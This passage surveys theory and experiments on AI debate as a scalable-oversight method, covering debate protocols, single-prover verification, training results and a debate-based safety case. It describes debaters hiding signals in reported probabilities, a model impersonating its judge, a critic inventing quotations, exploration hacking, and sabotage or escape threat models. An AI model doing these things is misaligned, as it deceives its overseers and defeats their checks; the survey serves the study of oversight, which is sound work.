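An honest Alice always wins, so her chance of winning exceeds a lying Alice's by at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate widens this gap. For four levels of unanimous nine-way majorities, where ρ is 1.8, about 46 debates expose a lie with 99% probability. For four levels of nine-way conjunctions, reaching the same probability takes about 30,000 debates.

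The same Bob works against every Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Votes over many subclaims also become practical, since a short formula gives the weights for a majority of 99 papers. For an arbitrary combining rule, though, Bob may still have to consider up to 2^q sets of subclaims.

Bob's part consists of a calculation and a random draw, so a short program could play it, and the protocol makes no use of what Bob knows. If he has noticed that clause 612 is bad, the prescribed odds stay the same. Li and colleagues ask whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

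The guarantee for honest Alice assumes that she makes no mistakes. Suppose the claim about the papers is true, but she has misjudged three of the 66 she counts as supporting it. She loses 4.5% of debates, but over the 16 debates needed to expose a liar with 99% probability, she loses at least once about half the time. The judge could tolerate a few losses here, because a liar would lose much more often. In a deep debate a liar may lose as rarely as once in ρᵈ debates, so an honest debater would have to lose even less often for the judge to tell them apart.

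### What "instance-optimal" covers

An algorithm is *instance-optimal* if no competitor does much better on any particular input. Li and colleagues compare their protocol with every protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions. They prove a lower bound of about ρᵈ queries, which matches the number their protocol uses up to a logarithmic factor. The proof generalizes the argument about the contract with one spoiled clause. For any checker that makes m queries, they find a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, but that the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that makes far fewer than ρᵈ queries would therefore usually miss the change.

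Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound. Its judge asks only one question, but the bound also counts Bob's queries, and Bob has to predict the answers to all qᵈ questions.

The formal theorem also assumes a fixed tree of subclaims. It shows that nobody can check the interval argument for 97 being prime with far fewer than eight queries, but it doesn't show that every argument for 97 being prime needs that many. The protocol is optimal for a given argument, but it is still up to Alice to find a better one.

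The upper and lower bounds match only if all the splits are about equally sensitive. For example, if a nine-way conjunction sits above three levels of unanimous majorities, the lower bound is on the order of 52 queries. But a single limit of ρ = 9 lets a lying Alice use conjunctions at every level, and catching her could take thousands of debates. Setting a separate limit for each level would avoid this.

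### Choosing ρ without knowing it

Designers still choose the limit ρ beforehand, but they don't have to know whether Alice's argument satisfies it, because Bob calculates the sensitivity during the debate. When Alice loses, they can see whether her argument was too fragile or her final answer was false. They could therefore start with a low limit and raise it only when she loses because her argument was too fragile, although Li and colleagues don't propose this. Each increase would make a reliable check take more work, but the protocol would still check lies reliably.

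A limit that is too low can reward exaggeration. Suppose the limit ρ is 4 and exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so the claim is true. If Alice reports this count honestly, the sensitivity is 50, which exceeds the limit, and she loses at once. If she says that 66 papers support the claim, she passes the check and wins 76% of debates with one split. Repeated debates would expose her, but training on single debates would teach her to overstate the evidence for true claims.

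### Convincing a judge with one AI system

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can get two suitable debaters. The models must have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one must be truthful. Chen and colleagues worry most about truthfulness, because it depends on the 2018 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debate theorems prove that honest strategies do well, but developers still have to train models to use them. With a single prover, protecting the judge doesn't require training an honest opponent.

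A single prover can't convince an efficient judge about every computation that uses an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that extends this limit to provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting either the computation or the oracle.

They require the computation to be *robust*. A procedure is ε-robust if, on every input, changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same. If a changed answer leads the procedure to ask different questions later, a later answer counts as changed only if it differs from the correct answer to the new question.

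The simplest protocol for robust procedures works as follows:

1. Alice runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. She sends the judge a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that commits her to it. Finding a different record with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible.
3. She proves cryptographically that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and makes the procedure output 1. The judge's software checks this proof without reading the record.
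4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
5. People answer the revealed questions, and the judge accepts if all their answers match Alice's.

If the correct output is 0, more than a fraction ε of the answers in Alice's record must be wrong. The random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For a majority vote in which at least two thirds of the papers are always on one side, ε is about 1/6, so the judge checks 12 papers, even if there are 99,000.

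Alice has to commit to the record before she learns which entries the judge will check, because otherwise she could correct only those. She also has to prove that the procedure asks the recorded questions, or she could fill the record with easy ones and answer them correctly.

Chen and colleagues prove several versions. In the table, D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, and a is the number of successive stages in which questions depend on earlier answers. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, except in the last entry.

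| Setting | Cheating prover's computing power | Judge's oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed by the input | Unlimited | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, questions in a stages | Unlimited | a/ε | aD |
| Robust, any questions | Polynomial | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial | 1 | log n |

In every version, Alice's computing time is polynomial in the size of the procedure. As in doubly-efficient debate, she has to carry out the whole procedure and predict every human answer. The judge also needs a description of the procedure from the start, so the protocols don't help with tasks that nobody knows how to specify. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem.

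### Robustness on one side only

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) requires robustness only when the claim is false. Every record that makes a false claim look true must contain at least a fraction ε of wrong answers.

A procedure can be robust on false claims without being robust in the sense of Chen and colleagues. Suppose a procedure declares an odd number prime only if the number passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base. For a prime, one wrong answer changes the result, so the procedure isn't robust in their sense. But an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the bases, and Alice would have to falsify all of those results to make it look prime. The procedure is therefore robust on false claims, with ε = 3/4, and nobody has to replace the conjunction with a majority vote.

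Goldwasser and Kalai also remove the back-and-forth. Alice attaches a short proof to her result and can update it after each step of a continuing task. The judge holds a secret key that keeps Alice from knowing which answers the proof will reveal for checking.

Some kind of secret is provably hard to avoid. Consider a procedure that asks Q questions about its input and takes the majority answer. If the public setup information is much shorter than the input, and a verifier without secrets or random choices makes far fewer than Q queries, a cheating prover can sometimes get a false result accepted, even though the procedure is robust on that input.

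### Does human judgement fit?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is error-prone. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy can increase the number of checks needed. If one lawyer judges each of the contract's 1,024 clauses, Alice can hide a bad clause by falsifying one answer, or 0.098% of the total. With nine lawyers per clause, she has to falsify five answers out of 9,216, or 0.054%. At the rate 2/ε, the number of random checks rises from 2,048 to about 3,700, although reading the whole contract takes only 1,024 judgements. Taking a majority vote on each clause and then requiring every clause to pass fails here for the same reason it fails to make an argument stable. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model redundancy formally and which realistic tasks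 are robust.

Where robustness holds, it also protects against shared human biases. If the judges are systematically wrong about 5% of the papers in a vote with a two-thirds margin, the result stays the same no matter how their errors are correlated.

The restriction on the oracle is much harder for people to meet. In this version, the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial that the judge can evaluate at any point of a large finite field. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial and all her answers in another, commits to both, and proves that the procedure accepts with those answers. The judge then uses one oracle query to check that the two polynomials agree at a random point. Even if one answer in a million is wrong, the polynomials disagree at almost every point, so the procedure doesn't have to be robust.

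The random point, however, almost never corresponds to a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues point out that any database has a low-degree extension, but evaluating it at a random point generally requires processing the entire database. They present the result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A judge could use such a model in place of people, but the proof would then certify agreement with the model.

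### Signed answers

Another option, studied independently by Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, and by Goldwasser and Kalai, is an oracle that attaches a digital signature to each answer. Alice collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that the procedure outputs 1 when it uses them. She can't forge a signature, so even one false answer invalidates the proof. The judge needs neither a second debater nor a robust procedure, and in Goldwasser and Kalai's version makes no oracle queries.

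This works well for a database whose owner can sign records automatically. Chiesa and colleagues also suggest that a physician could sign medical judgements. But an AI system can predict a person's answer and not their signature, so people have to make every judgement the procedure uses. For a new contract, lawyers would sign 1,024 verdicts. Many auditors could reuse those verdicts, but the method doesn't reduce the work of producing them. If trusted hardware signs a model's predictions instead, the judge has to trust the model.

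### The four assumptions side by side

The protocols without signatures or low-degree oracles all limit how much damage errors can do, but they measure the errors differently.

| Assumption | What may go wrong | Permitted effect | May errors be correlated? | Does soundness need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz (doubly-efficient debate) | The stated probability of each human answer | The chance of output 1 moves by less than K times the largest error | Misstated probabilities may all lean the same way, but each answer is a separate draw | Yes |
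| ρ-stability (prover-estimator debate) | Bob's probabilities for the subclaims | The result is wrong with at most ρ times the largest marginal error | Yes, in any way | No |
| ε-robustness (single prover) | Up to a fraction ε of all oracle answers | None | Yes, in any pattern | Yes |
| Fractional block sensitivity at most ρ (Li and colleagues) | Alice's true-or-false answers to the subclaims | Any set of errors that changes the result has at least 1/ρ of the total weight | Yes, in any pattern | Bob checks it, so nobody has to assume it |

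ρ-stability and the limit used by Li and colleagues are the same measure applied to different answers. Prover-estimator debate needs a low value at the correct answers, which the judge doesn't know. Bob calculates it at the answers Alice states. An honest Alice states the correct ones, so both protocols accept the same arguments from her.

Soundness's dependence on the robustness assumption matters most when designers misjudge a task. Suppose they assume that the contract procedure is 10% robust, so the judge checks 20 random clauses. If one clause is bad and Alice falsifies only the answer for that clause, she passes 98% of the time. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, the same argument has a sensitivity of 1,024, and Alice loses before anyone checks a clause.

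If a human can judge each claim directly, the following values hold for a conjunction of 99 true claims and for a majority vote in which 66 of 99 claims are on the correct side.

| Assumption | Conjunction of 99 | Majority, 66 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz | K = 99; about 195 billion human answers per challenge | K ≈ 2.8; about 160 million |
| ρ-stability | ρ = 99; about 9,800 training debates | ρ ≈ 3.9; about 15 |
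| ε-robustness | One wrong answer is enough; people check all 99 | ε ≈ 1/6; 25 checks |
| Sensitivity at Alice's answers | 99; about 450 debates | About 3.9; 16 debates |

The figures measure different things. The first row uses the constants from the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which are larger than necessary. The second uses the optimistic rule that training detects a reward gap of 1/N after N debates. The last two give the effort needed to expose a lie with 99% probability. The protocol of Li and colleagues needs fewer checks for the majority than uniform spot checking does, because Bob ignores the 33 papers that Alice already counts against herself.

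None of the four makes checking the conjunction less work than reading all 99 claims. They differ on arguments that depend on one known claim. If a program has 1,000 functions and only one contains a bug, the claim "there is a bug" has K and ρ equal to 1, but one wrong answer out of 1,000 overturns it, so it isn't robust to even 0.1% of wrong answers. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob puts all the weight on the function that Alice names. Uniform spot checks would usually miss that function, unless Alice first rewrites the procedure to examine only that function. Li and colleagues note that every ε-robust procedure has a fractional block sensitivity of at most on the order of 1/ε. This example shows that the converse is false.

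The single-prover protocols also require a complete record, whereas a recursive debate explores only one path at a time. With ten levels of unanimous nine-way majorities, the record contains about 3.5 billion answers. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice states 90 answers per debate, and about 1,640 debates expose a lie with 99% probability, so she states roughly 150,000 answers in total. People judge about 1,640 final claims with either kind of protocol. Alice avoids writing the other answers only if she can tell whether a high-level subclaim is true without working through the millions of final claims beneath it.

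## Can real AI systems meet the assumptions about the debaters?

The theorems assume that debaters can tell whether a high-level subclaim is true without working through everything beneath it. The theorems also assume that honest debaters can predict human answers, that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows, and that training finds the strategies the proofs describe. Experiments with language models have so far tested little of this.

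### Predicting what people would say

A prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging one small claim, and Alice has to know how the person will decide. The requirement is stricter in doubly-efficient debate with noisy judgements. Even when K is 1, an honest debater's estimate of the share of people who would say "yes" has to be within about 0.08 percentage points of the true share.

People can't judge millions of training debates, so a model would often stand in for the human judge, and it would have to respond to debates as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker language models. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance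 (p = 0.068). So a model that agrees with people about single questions may still respond differently to an argument. The formal protocols reduce this risk because the judge sees one small claim instead of a long exchange.

### Knowing the answer to every subclaim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *A-provable* if a single strategy available to Alice lets her write every piece of the complete argument, answer every subclaim correctly and answer the original question. Without those answers, an honest Alice can't reliably find Bob's errors.

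Suppose Alice is a model that has seen so many pull requests that she can tell at a glance whether a new one works, but she has no idea which of the three test suites would succeed. In the earlier example, where ρ and d are both 2, she still earns 1/8 if Bob tells the truth, because her opening answer is right. Bob can take that reward away by giving the working code a 0% chance of working, so the opening draw never matches her answer. He then keeps his later probabilities consistent with 0%. She can recover the reward only by showing where those later probabilities are wrong. If she has to guess the direction of each error, she earns nothing on average. The true answer then earns her no more than a false one, so training doesn't favor it.

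If Alice has only partial knowledge, Bob may still be able to lie without penalty. Suppose 85% of Alice's final claims are true and she can't tell which. If Bob assigns each one a probability of 85%, she gains nothing on average by answering "too high" or "too low", so he can be 15 percentage points off on every true claim without penalty. These errors are enough to support a complete lie about the main claim if the argument's total ρ is about 7 or more.

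The formal condition is stricter still, because it allows no mistakes within a question. An argument that splits each claim into nine subclaims, over four levels, has 7,380 subclaims. If Alice gets one in 10,000 wrong at random, she answers all of them correctly on fewer than half of all questions. A single debate asks her about only 36, so a working system could probably tolerate more errors than the definition allows, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove a version of the result that allows for them.

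A model that knows the correct verdict can also have trouble convincing a judge of it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to criticize solutions to mathematics problems. The model learned to label solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading a weaker judge model of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy, so the result provides little evidence about whether the critic could have put its reasons into words.

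Some knowledge may not be based on such reasons. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes noted that even a protocol that could recognize large, fragile but honest arguments would miss whatever a model knows but can't argue for, as in her translation example.

### Bob has to know what Alice knows

The soundness theorem lets Bob call Alice's strategy at every step of his computation, which is why Irving's answer to Gurkenglas relied on the debaters having the same heuristics.

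Gurkenglas replied that there were probably good reasons for this assumption, but that the paper didn't seem to mention it. Irving agreed that the paper should have stated it explicitly. He and his colleagues had worked for years with debaters of similar ability and computing power, and the word "heuristic" had not made it into the final text. In practice, he wrote, Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two models are similar and Bob can attend to her thoughts or her context. This fails if Alice is stronger than Bob or very different from him, and any result of this kind needs some "B knows what A knows" invariant.

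Because of this condition, the theorem gives no guarantee when a small, well-understood model is used as Bob to supervise a much stronger Alice. Developers might like to use this setup to save effort.

Even an exact copy of Alice can lack something she knows. In the theorem, her strategy is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same choices. A language model usually samples its words at random and may reason in private before it answers. If Alice decides during that reasoning to put a bug in line 7, a fresh copy given the same task might put one in line 12. Bob then needs to see her reasoning, not just have her weights. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both roles, but neither debater sees the other's private reasoning.

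### What training has to find

The proof that a suitable Bob exists constructs him through corrections that require the true answers, so developers can't build him the same way. They have to find him through training, using only the rewards that debates produce.

The target is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* with Alice as leader. Bob plays a best reply to whatever strategy Alice commits to, and she commits to the strategy that earns her the most against those replies, though both players may be slightly suboptimal. Alice can commit first because an honest Alice with a suitable argument does well against every Bob. Bob has to follow because the proof constructs his strategy for one particular Alice.

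For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update Bob several times for each update of Alice. For example, if Alice learns that half of all bugs are in the error-handling block, she gains an advantage by steering debates there until Bob adjusts his probabilities. Updating her before he adjusts would reinforce her lie. If he adjusts first, the advantage is gone before her next update.

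They also suggest getting Bob's probabilities from repeated samples or from the probabilities a language model assigns to its next words. The protocol needs the probability of each combination of answers, so a separate probability for each subclaim isn't enough. Repeated samples can provide the probabilities of these combinations if Bob answers about all the subclaims together in each sample.

It is unclear whether ordinary training reaches such an equilibrium, and UK AISI offers only weak evidence that it does. Algorithms can solve Stackelberg games quickly when all the strategies can be listed in a table, but a neural network has too many possible strategies to list. Gradient descent could also stop at a pair of strategies that only a large change would improve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the field for studying which answers debate can certify and argues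 that the theory should center on learning.

### Accurate reports with a hidden aim

Even when training succeeds in this sense, the debaters still have some freedom. In the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at every step, and the judge tolerates small errors. Holland and colleagues study how Alice could use this tolerance to send a hidden signal. For example, the debate might be about whether a bridge is unsafe, while Alice also wants to signal whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. She adds the same tiny amount to every reported probability if it did, and subtracts that amount if it didn't.

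A shift smaller than 1/(16d), where d = 150K is the protocol's precision parameter, provably leaves Alice's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the procedure M outputs 1. The information that the record reveals about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until little remains to reveal. For K = 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points, so Alice would need about 5.8 million steps, ignoring constant factors, to reveal most of one hidden bit. The result covers steps on which human judgement is uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%.

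The signal is slow, but the weakness in the incentives is general. Training rewards Alice for winning, and many ways of arguing win equally often, so the reward doesn't discourage her from choosing among them for a purpose of her own. Even when the verdict is correct, she may have been unfair in selecting what else the judge learned.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a constant shift does not. The check catches shifts of at least 1/(d√W), so a window of 256 steps catches a shift of 1/(16d). Honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates when the answer is "yes", and the shifting Alice wins at most 0.7%. However, the judge has to audit every step in the window, and smaller shifts require longer windows.

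These theorems don't apply to prover-estimator debate, where Alice has even more choices because she writes the subclaims herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in subclaims as a problem for future protocols.

### What the experiments have tested

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), by two Harvard students, seems to be the only published attempt to train language models on something close to the full protocol. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob were separately trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Alice split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, Bob gave each subclaim a probability, and Alice chose where to continue. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

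Following the Stackelberg idea, they updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he had the passage.

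Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the incentives in the theory fail to translate into strategies that gradient-based training can learn. Experiments on models that can't write a relevant subclaim can't show what happens when a capable Alice tries to deceive a capable Bob, and Guan and Hou name model size and shallow debates as likely causes of their results. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, since they trained Bob directly on the larger models' labels for the subclaims. Such labels would not exist for questions that nobody can check.

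The experiment did not test obfuscation, since it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. It also did not measure stability. Guan and Hou looked at whether subclaims stayed on the topic of the claim above them, not at how many wrong answers would overturn that claim. They also had the larger models judge each final claim several times and took a majority vote, which makes the final judgement less noisy but does not make the argument itself more stable.

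Larger models learn simpler forms of debate. In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, Bob wrote one critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. When Alice was trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell after an early peak. With Bob, her accuracy peaked later and stayed high.

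| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

Using a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic. This fits the theory's requirement that Bob keep adapting to her. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other, they saw no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018.

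Bob, however, did not become honest. Telling him to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because he earned reward only by attacking Alice's solution. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, and when the judge was weakened further, he invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think players will fool the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

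A judge may also fail to use good criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles without training them. A critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable additional benefit. Elasky and colleagues state that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones.

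None of these experiments measured how often a model's honest argument is stable, and no other published work seems to have done so. All three used questions with known answers, on which obfuscation may be rare. In 2025, Barnes asked for studies with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She wanted researchers to test whether debate finds the right answer with very high reliability, not only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. A gain of two percentage points on mathematics problems is statistically significant, but it is far from showing very high reliability.

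### What a safety case would require

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The argument has four main claims:

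1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. An error rate that low can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The assumptions about the debaters enter through the first two claims. The sketch names the evidence it would need for most of them.

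| Assumption | Evidence the sketch asks for | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| People judge final claims well | Trial debates, and comparison with known answers in fields like mathematics | Unknown biases may remain where nobody has the answers |
| The simulated judge answers as people would | Tests showing that it is incapable of scheming | Open for capable models |
| True answers have step-by-step arguments | Theoretical arguments | Some truths may rest only on heuristics |
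| Bob needs little more computing power than Alice | A proof | Proved for a fixed number of subclaims per split |
| Training finds the equilibrium | Signs that progress has leveled off, and proof that the models aren't holding back | No known method gives such proof |
| Arguments are stable | None named | No measurements |

A model may hold back by avoiding certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. For example, Bob might never use a good objection that he doesn't want people to learn about. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward then falls sharply, the earlier training had not found Bob's best reply to her. Kenton and colleagues found that training overcame written instructions to give wrong answers, but they call this a mild test. A model that has learned to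 hide its abilities could be much harder to correct.

The blank entry for stability looks more serious after the 2026 correction. In its online version of the sketch, UK AISI suggested that researchers might turn an unstable computation into a stable one, but the main known way to do that, voting on independent evidence, no longer works. In prover-estimator debate, Alice also still answers questions without stable arguments, although the sketch states that the protocol returns no answer to them, which would make it safe for all questions. A developer would therefore need some way to recognize those questions and discard the answers.

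Another limit of the theorem affects the fourth claim. The theorem bounds only the average rate of lies. If the system takes a million actions over 1,000 separate runs and gets one in a thousand wrong, it could make one mistake per run or save all 1,000 for a single paper. Buhl and colleagues plan to guard against the second case with frequent retraining, resets between runs and repeated debates about each finished paper. They acknowledge that separate runs might still coordinate without communicating, because the runs come from the same model.

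Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can make the argument strong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the approach itself, because alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them to track and reduce hazards from the first design to the end of a system's life. The debate sketch does extend into deployment through continued training. It lists three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code hidden in the output, and the system's escape from the data center) but analyzes only the first.
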